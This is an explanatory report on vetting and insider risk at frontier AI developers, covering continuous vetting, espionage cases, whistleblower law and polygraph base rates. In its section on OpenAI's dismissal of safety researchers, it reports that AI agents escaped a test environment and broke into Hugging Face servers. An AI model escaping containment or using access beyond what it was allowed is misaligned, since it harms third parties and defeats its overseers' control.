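2. **Record checks.** Automated systems search for new information in criminal, credit, travel, terrorism and other records. In one FBI service, called Rap Back, the bureau keeps a person's fingerprints and sends a notice if police later arrest them.
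3. **Alert.** A new record can trigger an alert, as can a report from the employee or from another office, such as human resources or counterintelligence.
4. **Validation.** Staff check that the record belongs to the right person, is new and is serious enough to pursue.
5. **Inquiry.** If the alert needs more work, an authorised investigator gathers documents or conducts interviews.
6. **Decision.** The agency closes the matter or reconsiders whether to trust the person, and records any change.
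7. **Removal.** The agency ends the checks when the person stops working for the government.

Suppose police arrest a cleared engineer for drink-driving. A fingerprint match produces an alert within days, and an investigator obtains the court papers. If the engineer reported the arrest and has no history of heavy drinking, the agency may well close the case. But it must act immediately on any alert that suggests an imminent and serious threat.

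When an employee with an unresolved alert moves to a more sensitive job at another agency, ODNI and OPM require the new agency to resolve the alert once it takes over primary responsibility.

### How many people it covers, and how much time it saves

By the end of March 2026, continuous vetting covered 74 percent of the federal workforce subject to vetting, or well over four million people. The Performance Accountability Council reported that coverage had grown slowly, from 70 percent three quarters earlier. Coverage was only 35 percent in public-trust jobs that are not sensitive for national security, although the Council had aimed to enroll everyone in those jobs by September 2025. It now aims to cover the whole workforce by September 2028.

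The Council lowered its rating of this part of the reform from "fair" to "poor" because agencies were adopting it too slowly. It still judged that the reform had substantially improved the government's ability to identify and resolve problems. Because agencies have almost stopped requesting old-style reinvestigations, people not enrolled in continuous vetting could go years without either kind of check.

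The Council's report does not give the number of alerts or the share that prove relevant. DCSA had 27,000 follow-up cases open in June 2026, about six for every 1,000 people enrolled, which gives a partial measure. That figure leaves out alerts that staff closed without an investigator, and many of the 27,000 may turn out to be harmless.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much time continuous vetting can save. If a problem is equally likely to arise at any point between two checks, it will wait for half the interval on average:

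**average wait = time between checks ÷ 2**

| Type of check | Time between checks | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Former Secret reinvestigation | 10 years | 5 years |
| Former Top Secret reinvestigation | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| SL5 Task Force's March draft, lowest level | 18 months | 9 months |
| SL5 Task Force's March draft, highest level | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Automated record checks | Days to weeks | Days to weeks |

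By this estimate, continuous vetting can reveal a problem about two and a half years earlier for someone with a Top Secret clearance and five years earlier for someone with a Secret one. The gain is smaller when the employee or a colleague would have reported the problem anyway, and there is none when the problem leaves no record, as with a secret friendship with a foreign intelligence officer.

### What a private employer can check continuously

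Frequent rescreening would let a company find new problems sooner than the old federal system did, but the company would search fewer records. Screening firms sell continuous monitoring of court and jail data, and some also monitor credit files. These firms can't give a developer the federal records that are most useful against spies.

| Information | Government continuous vetting | Private developer |
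|---|---|---|
| New arrests | FBI notices matched by fingerprint | Commercial court and jail data, with gaps |
| Debts | Credit records | Credit monitoring with permission, and in California only for certain jobs |
| Suspicious bank transactions | Federal financial database | No access |
| Foreign travel | Government travel records | Mostly what the employee reports |
| Suspected terrorist links | Federal databases | Public sanctions lists only |
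| Conduct at work | Reports from the agency | The company's own computer logs and personnel files |

A company has an advantage in the last row because it can see that an engineer has copied unusual files or stopped coming to meetings. A federal database might show nothing until police make an arrest.

The notice and consent rules for reports on applicants generally also apply when a screening firm monitors current staff. A developer in California would be safer giving new notice for each report. The state's limits on using arrest records still apply, although an employer may ask about a charge that is awaiting trial.

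Asking openly also helps in practice, because employees who know what the company checks can correct a mistake or explain a debt before either becomes a crisis. Employees who discover secret monitoring may move their conversations to personal devices, where the security team can see less.

### Reporting foreign contacts and travel

Because a company can't search border records or intelligence files, it has to rely on employees to report much of this information. A 2017 government directive already requires people with US clearances to report most personal travel abroad in advance, along with certain close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals. Those with higher clearances must also report things like foreign bank accounts and property.

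A developer would need a narrower rule for reporting foreign contacts, because many of its employees' colleagues, relatives and co-authors are foreign nationals. If staff had to report every conversation with a foreign national, the security team would receive thousands of useless reports. The developer could instead ask staff to report foreign payments, close relationships that began recently, requests for non-public information and approaches from anyone who seems to be working for a government. The rule should apply to US citizens as well.

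If an employee reports travel in advance, the company can lend them a clean laptop and explain what to do if border officers demand a password. A short conversation after the trip may reveal that a friendly stranger at a conference asked detailed questions about a training run. The employee is more likely to mention this if the company treats it as useful information rather than evidence of disloyalty.

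Chinese authorities have reportedly imposed stricter controls. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that the US government might detain them. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The Information reported the same year that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had handed in their passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and it's unclear how many people the restrictions covered.

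The Chinese reporting duties resemble those for Americans with clearances, but taking passports goes much further. A US developer can't stop an employee from leaving the country, but it can withhold sensitive access from someone who refuses to report travel, as long as it applies the rule consistently and does not discriminate by national origin.

### Insider-risk teams

An unusual download or an unexplained trip rarely means much without context. Larger companies therefore often bring security, human resources (HR) and legal staff together in an insider-risk team. For example, security software might flag a researcher who copied a large dataset at 3 a.m. An HR colleague may know that he was working from Tokyo that week, and his manager can confirm that he needed the data. If that explains the download, the team's lawyer can stop the security staff from reading his private messages.

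Most alerts will concern innocent people. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and its monitoring software wrongly flags one in 200 of them each week. That is 15 false alerts a week, or 780 a year. Even if the software also caught one thief a year, more than 99 percent of its alerts would be false. The company should usually start by quietly checking the facts, because suspending people automatically would disrupt its work and teach staff to fear the system.

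The team's analysts also need close supervision, because they can see which employees are in debt, in dispute with a manager or about to resign. A dishonest analyst could sell that information to a recruiter. The company can limit the risk by hiding names until an alert has passed an initial review and by logging every search the analysts make.

An employee in difficulty may need help more than investigation. Counselling, emergency loans or a temporary change of duties could reduce the pressure that a recruiter would exploit. Colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is struggling, and they will be more willing to speak up if most reports lead to support. However, federal disability law generally allows a company to ask current employees medical questions only when the questions relate to the job and the business needs the answers.

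Developers also have to adapt monitoring for their European offices. UK employers should normally assess the effect on privacy before starting intrusive monitoring, and can justify covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances. In Germany, elected works councils have a say over software that can monitor staff. A company that designed a system for San Francisco may therefore have to change the settings or delay the launch in Munich.

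### When people change jobs or leave

When an employee changes jobs within the company, the company should check whether the new post requires deeper screening and remove access that only the old post required. Managers tend to remember the screening check because the employee can't start work without new permissions. Old permissions can remain for years because they cause no immediate inconvenience.

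When an employee leaves, the company should promptly close their accounts, collect their devices and badges, and change any shared passwords. HR should tell the security team as soon as someone resigns, because an employee planning to take files may copy them before the last day. The security team can then review recent downloads while the company can still ask the employee about them.

A developer has less control over employees after they leave. The March draft includes post-employment restrictions for people at the highest sensitivity level, but California law voids most agreements that stop someone from working for a competitor. The developer can still enforce its trade-secret rights.

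A developer should also avoid using exit agreements to silence criticism. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. A promise never to criticise a company mainly protects its reputation, unlike a promise to keep model weights secret, which protects it against theft.

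### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three staff who worked on AI safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a serious incident that the company had revealed in July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

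OpenAI's first statement, on October 1, accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI later said that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied punishing them for speaking out, and an internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not publish the details of the alleged violations.

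In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside their jobs or leaking information about less easily monitored models to a news outlet. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

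Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. According to the letter, she had permission to use it for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. If the letter is correct, OpenAI dismissed her over access that its own staff had failed to remove.

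Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, citing the way he had communicated with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI disputes that explanation.

Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) includes another account, in which OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, which had joined METR's investigation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

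Disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking on their own, because a careful researcher might also use them to limit what a stolen phone would reveal. California law lets an employer request personal messages that it reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation, so the reported check was not necessarily unlawful. But if safety researchers expect such a check after talking to an outside expert, some will stop consulting outside experts, even when their job requires it.

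The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The researchers could have broken an information rule while doing legitimate safety work, and OpenAI could have enforced that rule more strictly because their work was inconvenient. To judge, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policies in force when the researchers sent them, and how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats responded to the dispute by asking OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and whether the company had dismissed others for raising concerns. Their letter, which Constantin describes, cited a report that two employees had warned executives about inadequate monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face breach. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to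 keep releases on schedule.

### Which whistleblowers the law protects

US law protects some staff who warn about AI but leaves large gaps. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, and most protections for private staff apply only to particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects staff at listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, but a company may develop a dangerous model without committing fraud or breaking any other law.

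California has broader rules. Its general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to certain people inside the company. SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Sayidali and colleagues object that the law sets the threshold for catastrophic danger too high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

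These laws may offer little help to the three former OpenAI researchers. Their public accounts mostly describe work with outside safety groups, and SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and certain colleagues, not to a private research organisation. They might have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for making a protected warning internally.

Members of Congress have made several proposals to close the gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover private employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with similar protections that would also cover contractors. A separate bipartisan bill would protect people who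 report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

UK law can protect workers who report a danger to health or safety, and they do not have to show that their employer broke the law. The conditions are stricter for disclosures to the press or other outsiders. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

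A developer can give its staff clearer protection without waiting for Congress. Its insider-risk team should not try to identify anyone who reported a danger to a regulator. Before the developer dismisses an employee who recently raised a safety concern, a reviewer outside security and the employee's management line should examine the evidence. The employee should also receive written reasons and a chance to answer them, as contractors' staff normally do when the government proposes to revoke a clearance.

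Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI told NPR that it agreed with their recommendations. A written rule could name the approved organisations, the information staff may share and the person who can authorise exceptions. Researchers would then know the limits before sending a message, and investigators would have a fixed standard for judging it.

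## What vetting catches and what it misses

Only a few cases of suspected theft or spying by AI company staff have reached the courts. In the two best-documented cases, the engineer had real qualifications and work history, and the discovery came more than a year after he started. An ordinary background check would probably have found nothing wrong with either man when he joined.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

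Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations at OpenAI. The charge carries up to five years in prison and does not cover spying or theft of trade secrets. No court has decided whether he is guilty. The dates below come mainly from the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) and ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). The detail about the bag comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

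| Date | Event, including the prosecution's allegations |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Alfozan becomes a US permanent resident |
| July 2025 | He joins OpenAI as an engineer |
| 2025 and 2026 | A member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tries to recruit him to an AI venture |
| September 28, 2026 | He hides a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room |
| September 30 | OpenAI staff find the recorder |
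| October 5 | He enters the room and appears to look behind the television; security staff find a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet |
| October 9 | The FBI arrests him, three days before his one-way flight to Saudi Arabia |

A check in July 2025 would have found an applicant who had studied at MIT and Berkeley and worked in the Bay Area for about a decade. *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026) lists Meta as his previous employer. As a permanent resident he needed no export licence, and OpenAI could not lawfully have rejected him just for not being a citizen. His lawyers say his citizenship interview was scheduled for November 2026, so he might soon have become eligible for a security clearance.

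The alleged contact with the Saudi royal took place over WhatsApp, where an employer could not see it. In May 2026 the royal told Alfozan that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", according to a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). A rule that staff must report approaches from foreign officials might have alerted OpenAI, but only if he had obeyed it. People usually don't tell their employer about an outside job offer, even if they mean no harm.

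OpenAI's own systems offered a better chance of catching Alfozan. Prosecutors say he used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, and that cameras filmed him near a room he had no authority to enter. The searches were unremarkable alone, but together with the footage they would have justified questioning him. He also allegedly researched how to build a recorder and encrypt its memory card. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that he did this research through his wife's chatbot account, so OpenAI's monitoring of work accounts would have missed it.

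The company found the recorder within about two days, but its physical security may have missed weeks of earlier recording. In a November filing, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, as quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones, Moon reports.

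His lawyers, however, say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation so that the family could spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They also say prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. On November 24 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, and AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying there was "no spy story" at that point. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked another judge to return him to custody and that a hearing was set for December 3.

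Even if a jury accepts everything prosecutors have alleged so far, it may not learn whom the recordings were for. An engineer collecting material for his next job and one working for a foreign government could leave much the same evidence.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in May 2019 and began stealing from it three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material covered the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models.

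According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. He negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese company, then founded his own AI company in Shanghai and ran it while still employed by Google. In December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if Ding was at work while he was in China.

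Google caught one later upload that month. Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google found the earlier uploads only after he had resigned and it had learned that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The trade-secret convictions stand, and each carries up to ten years in prison. The court scheduled sentencing for September 1, and by October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret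 theft*.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should worry other developers more than a skilled theft would, because the engineer still went undetected for about 19 months at a company with one of the world's largest security teams, and a trained agent would presumably have done better.

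No check in 2019 could have revealed a relationship that began in 2022. Screening him again in 2023 might have, because a chief executive's name appears in company registers, investor presentations and search results. An analyst who read Chinese might have found it in an afternoon. Google could also have compared his badge records with his login locations.

### A departing engineer and an impostor

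A third case from an AI company involves no foreign government. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving to join OpenAI. According to the complaint, he had recently sold about $7 million of xAI stock. These were one side's claims in a civil suit. Together with a resignation, the sale would have been a good reason to check recent downloads, but it would not have justified an accusation, because many honest employees sell shares before changing jobs.

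Screening can also miss an applicant who is using a false identity. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer for its AI team. He had used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph, and had passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4's security software raised an alert almost as soon as he began loading malware onto the laptop the company had sent him, before he had reached any company data.

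KnowBe4 was lucky that its new hire was so impatient. If he had spent six months writing good code first, the company's security software might have had nothing to detect.

### What studies of American spies found

Governments have far more cases to study than AI companies do. The US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has collected them for decades. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), Katherine Herbig analysed 209 people, using mostly public sources such as court records and press reports. Some of the 209 people held no clearance.

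Well over half of the spies who began after 1990 volunteered, often by contacting a foreign embassy. Training staff to recognise recruiters therefore addresses only part of the problem. A volunteer has no recruiter for colleagues to notice, and the first outside contact may be a single message or visit.

Very few American spies are known to have taken a cleared job in order to spy. Most passed the vetting of their day and turned to espionage later. An exact percentage would be hard to defend because it depends on what people intended years before their arrest, and many never gave a reliable account. Ana Montes is a clear exception, because Cuba had recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Larry Wu-tai Chin, a CIA translator, was also working for China before he joined the agency and continued for about three decades.

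Vetting sometimes stops a placed insider. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American who had studied in Shanghai, $70,000 in total while he tried to get a job with the US government. He failed the State Department's entrance exam twice and then applied to the CIA. He lied about his foreign contacts during the agency's screening in 2010, and the FBI arrested him before he had seen any secrets. The public record doesn't settle whether the screening exposed him or investigators already knew about him. Either way, he had to lie to federal officials to hide those contacts, and lying to them was itself a crime.

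### Warnings that came after clearance

Four well-known insiders gave their employers some reason for concern after they had received access.

| Person | What he did | Warning after approval | How he came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | Spied for Moscow, 1985–1994 | Heavy drinking, and a $540,000 house bought with cash | Investigators matched his bank deposits to meetings with a Soviet official |
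| Robert Hanssen, FBI | Spied for Moscow on and off, 1979–2001 | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported suspicions in 1990 | The FBI bought a file on him from a Russian source |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Copied secret files and gave them to journalists, 2012–2013 | Disputes at work and an incomplete reinvestigation in 2011 | He named himself |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Posted secret documents online, 2022–2023 | Supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need | The documents spread on the internet |

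Ames earned less than $70,000 a year. A colleague reported his unexplained wealth in 1989, and banks had already told the Treasury about several of his large cash transactions. The CIA took years to connect these facts. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report on the case criticised the agency for not telling the 1991 examiner what it knew about his finances. Modern continuous vetting would have had a fair chance of flagging him within weeks.

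The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph in his 25-year career. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2003 that the bureau had reinvestigated him only once, and superficially. Hanssen searched the FBI's case database for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The bureau logged these searches but did not review the logs until he was under investigation. An AI company that logs every request to its internal assistant but never reads the logs would make the same mistake.

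Financial checks would have done little against Snowden or Teixeira, since neither leaked for money. The Air Force inspector general concluded in 2023 that several members of Teixeira's unit knew about his behaviour and did not report it fully. If any of them had, the service could probably have stopped the leak months earlier.

Teixeira also had problems on his record before he got his clearance. His school had suspended him over remarks about weapons, and local police had refused him a firearms licence because of them. He was 21 when the FBI arrested him, so the officials who vetted him had to judge threats he made as a teenager with little adult conduct to weigh against them.

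Snowden is harder to class as a vetting failure, because many people think he served the public. A federal appeals court later ruled that one of the surveillance programmes he revealed was unlawful, and Congress ended it in that form. A better reinvestigation in 2011 might have ended his access, but it would not have given him a channel he trusted for raising his objections.

### The spies missing from the studies

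These cases are a biased sample because researchers can study only spies who were caught, and those may have been more careless than the rest or unlucky in their foreign handlers. Defectors or purchased files exposed several of the most damaging spies. If the most careful spies never appear in the data, a profile based on the others will mainly help security teams catch careless ones.

Counts of the people vetting catches also leave out those it deters. Someone who might have sold secrets reads the questionnaire, decides the risk is too high and takes a job elsewhere. The employer has one fewer applicant and no way to count thefts prevented like this.

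Some indirect evidence suggests that deterrence works. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of crime research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. His remark fits Nagin's finding, although he had reason to blame the FBI's weak security for his own choices.

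Random drug testing in the US armed forces offers a closer comparison. Stephen Mehay and Rosalie Pacula compared military and civilian drug use in a 1999 study and concluded that testing had deterred a substantial amount of drug use in the military. But a urine test detects a chemical, and no equivalent test exists for disloyalty. A check will deter people less once they realise it can't detect what they are doing.

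For an AI company, this favours checks that staff know about and that sometimes find violations. Telling employees that the security team reviews large downloads costs almost nothing. Raising the legal penalty is less promising, since the prospect of a ten-year sentence on each count did not deter Ding from theft. Visible checks can also put off honest people. Scientists at US nuclear weapons laboratories objected strongly when the Energy Department expanded polygraph testing around 2000. An AI researcher with several job offers can leave more easily than a nuclear weapons designer.

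### Why most flags are wrong

Warning signs that look obvious after an arrest are hard for a security team to recognize beforehand, because thousands of other people also drink too much, resent a manager or have relatives abroad. Most studies of spies report how many had a problem such as money troubles, but don't measure how many of their honest colleagues had it too.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom five are hostile. It uses a screen that flags 80 percent of hostile people and 5 percent of honest ones, which is probably better than any screen that exists. The screen would flag four of the five hostile employees and about 250 of the 4,995 honest ones.

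**share of flags that are right = hostile people flagged ÷ all people flagged = 4 ÷ 254 ≈ 1.6%**

A flag raises the probability that an employee is hostile roughly sixteenfold, from one in 1,000 to about one in 63, but a flagged employee is still almost certainly innocent. A company that dismissed everyone on the list would remove four of the five hostile employees and lose 250 honest ones.

These results depend heavily on the assumption of five hostile employees. With only one, the screen would flag the same 250 honest people, and about 0.3 percent of its flags would be correct. Herbig's 209 cases over 69 years average about three a year, in a country where millions of people have held clearances at any one time, so known spies are far rarer than one in 1,000. The true rate must be higher, and frontier developers may attract more attention than a typical government office, but nobody has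 measured the rate at an AI company.

False alarms add up when the screen is repeated. If each annual round flagged a random 5 percent of honest staff, about 23 percent would be flagged at least once in five years. In practice, the same people would be flagged repeatedly, because their relatives still live in the same country and their student debts last for years. The false alarms would then fall on a smaller group, which might consist largely of immigrants.

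### The polygraph

Private employers in the United States mostly can't use polygraphs for screening, but intelligence agencies do. Researchers have studied the accuracy of polygraphs more than that of most other vetting methods. A polygraph records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and pulse while the examiner asks questions. In the most common test, the examiner compares reactions to relevant questions, such as whether the person has spied, with reactions to other questions that make most people a little uneasy.

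In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. Its best-known table covers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who take a test at least as accurate as the evidence supports for screening. Examiners catch more spies if they count mild reactions as a failure, but they also fail more honest people than if they count only strong ones.

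| Screen | Hostile people flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's screen above, 5,000 people | 4 of 5 | About 250 | 1.6% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10,000 people | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to spare honest people, 10,000 people | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

When the polygraph is set to flag few people, investigators can follow up on everyone it flags, but eight spies pass and may then be trusted more than before. The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

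*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 National Research Council report, reviewed 57 studies and found that polygraph tests about a specific event, such as a known theft, separated liars from truthful people at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Screening is harder because the examiner asks about broad categories of conduct and doesn't know whether anything happened. Most of the studies also used volunteers in mock crimes, who had little to lose and no training in how to beat the test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, said his handlers advised him to sleep well, relax and be friendly to the examiner.

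Supporters of the polygraph cite higher figures. In a 2011 survey, the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, reported an average accuracy of about 87 percent for the techniques it endorsed, excluding inconclusive results. William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research in 2019 and found that its quality had barely improved and that the Council's conclusions still held.

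The dispute hardly matters for mass screening. A test that correctly classified 87 percent of both hostile and honest people would still flag about 650 honest employees at the 5,000-person developer, and fewer than 1 percent of the people it flagged would be hostile.

The polygraph may be more useful for prompting confessions than for detecting lies. People reveal more when they believe a machine can detect a lie, and agencies report that applicants admit to crimes and drug use during polygraph sessions. A frightened honest person may also confess to something trivial and lose a job over it. A company that can't use the polygraph can still get part of the benefit by truthfully telling applicants which of their answers it will verify.

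### Looking twice, at fewer people

A company's suspicions are much more likely to be right if it treats a flag as a reason to ask another question. Suppose it follows up all 254 flags by checking each person's downloads, outside income and explanation, and this inquiry correctly identifies three of the four hostile employees but wrongly implicates 2 percent of the 250 honest ones. The company would then suspect three hostile people and five honest ones, so about 38 percent of its remaining suspicions would be right. That is too low to justify dismissing anyone without further evidence, but high enough to justify a serious investigation.

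Each stage takes time and can miss hostile employees. At 20 hours per inquiry, 254 inquiries would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three investigators working for a year. The second check also cleared one hostile employee, so the company has now missed two of five. The calculation works only if the second check uses different evidence from the first. If both checks flag people for having family in China, the same honest people will fail both.

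Narrowing access helps by reducing the number of people the company has to trust. Suppose only 100 of the 5,000 employees can copy the model weights. If hostile people are spread evenly through the company, about 1.6 percent of the screen's flags will still be right. But the screen now flags only about five people in the sensitive group, and the company can investigate all five in 100 hours. More importantly, even before any vetting, the expected number of hostile people who can reach the weights has fallen from five to 0.1.

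A determined spy would try to join the 100. If two of them were hostile, the screen would flag an average of 1.6 hostile people and about five honest colleagues, so about a quarter of the people flagged would be hostile. Screening works best for the jobs that attackers want most, because hostile people are more common there.

If vetting flags a weight custodian, the company can move that person to other work for two weeks while it checks. Doing the same for 254 people across the company would halt whole projects.

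Neither method would necessarily have stopped the recorder at OpenAI. The conference room held no weights, and Alfozan had no authority to be in it. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's research documentation was once kept in widely used tools such as Slack, and that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. A developer that wants to narrow access to its secrets also has to consider where people discuss them and who can enter those rooms.

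## How many years it would take to vet a whole developer

A developer with about 5,300 staff could run its own checks on all of them in roughly 6 to 18 months. Getting security clearances for the few hundred people who can reach its model weights would take 15 months to nearly five years. Clearing every eligible employee would take about two and a half to eight years. The ranges are wide because no agency has said how fast it would accept such cases, and because some steps depend on laws that Congress hasn't passed. The ranges also apply only if the company stops hiring, but Anthropic and OpenAI are both growing fast.

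Each estimate is the sum of three terms:

**time to finish = set-up time + (number of people ÷ cases accepted per month) + time for the last case**

Set-up covers everything that has to happen before the first case is submitted, such as hiring a screening firm or finding a government sponsor. The middle term is the time it takes to submit everyone's case. If a sponsor accepts 20 cases a month and the company has 400 people to clear, the last person waits 20 months before anyone opens their file. The final term is the time it takes to process that last file.

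### Headcounts and growth

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to figures from the company's registration filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). At that pace the workforce doubles about every eight and a half months.

The figures for OpenAI are less certain. Palyekar (2026), in *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026, FT reports*, relayed a newspaper account, based on two unnamed people, of a plan to grow from 4,500 people in March to 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not immediately verify the account. At that pace, OpenAI's staff would roughly double each year. Both companies were already growing quickly in 2023, when The Information reported that Anthropic had gone from 85 employees to 300 since the start of the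 year and OpenAI from 375 to 770 since February.

New employees don't all need the same vetting. OpenAI planned to put most of its new hires in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. A salesperson doesn't need access to the weights, so an ordinary background check is enough.

The estimates below use Anthropic's headcount of 5,300 because it is the most reliable figure. Submitting everyone for vetting would take about 50% longer at a company of 8,000.

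### Three vetting programmes

Each table cell shows the value for a fast programme before the slash and the value for a slow one after it. A single value applies to both.

| Input | Company checks on everyone | Top Secret clearances for staff with access to weights | Clearances for every eligible employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,300 (reported) | 200 / 400 (assumed) | 2,650 / 4,240 (assumes 50% / 80% are US citizens) |
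| Set-up, in months | 2 / 6 (assumed) | 3 / 18 (assumed) | 12 / 36 (assumed) |
| Cases accepted per month | 2,000 / 500 (assumed) | 50 / 20 (assumed) | 250 / 100 (assumed) |
| Last case, in months | 1 / 1.5 (assumed) | 8 (reported average) / 18 (assumed) | 8 (reported average) / 18 (assumed) |
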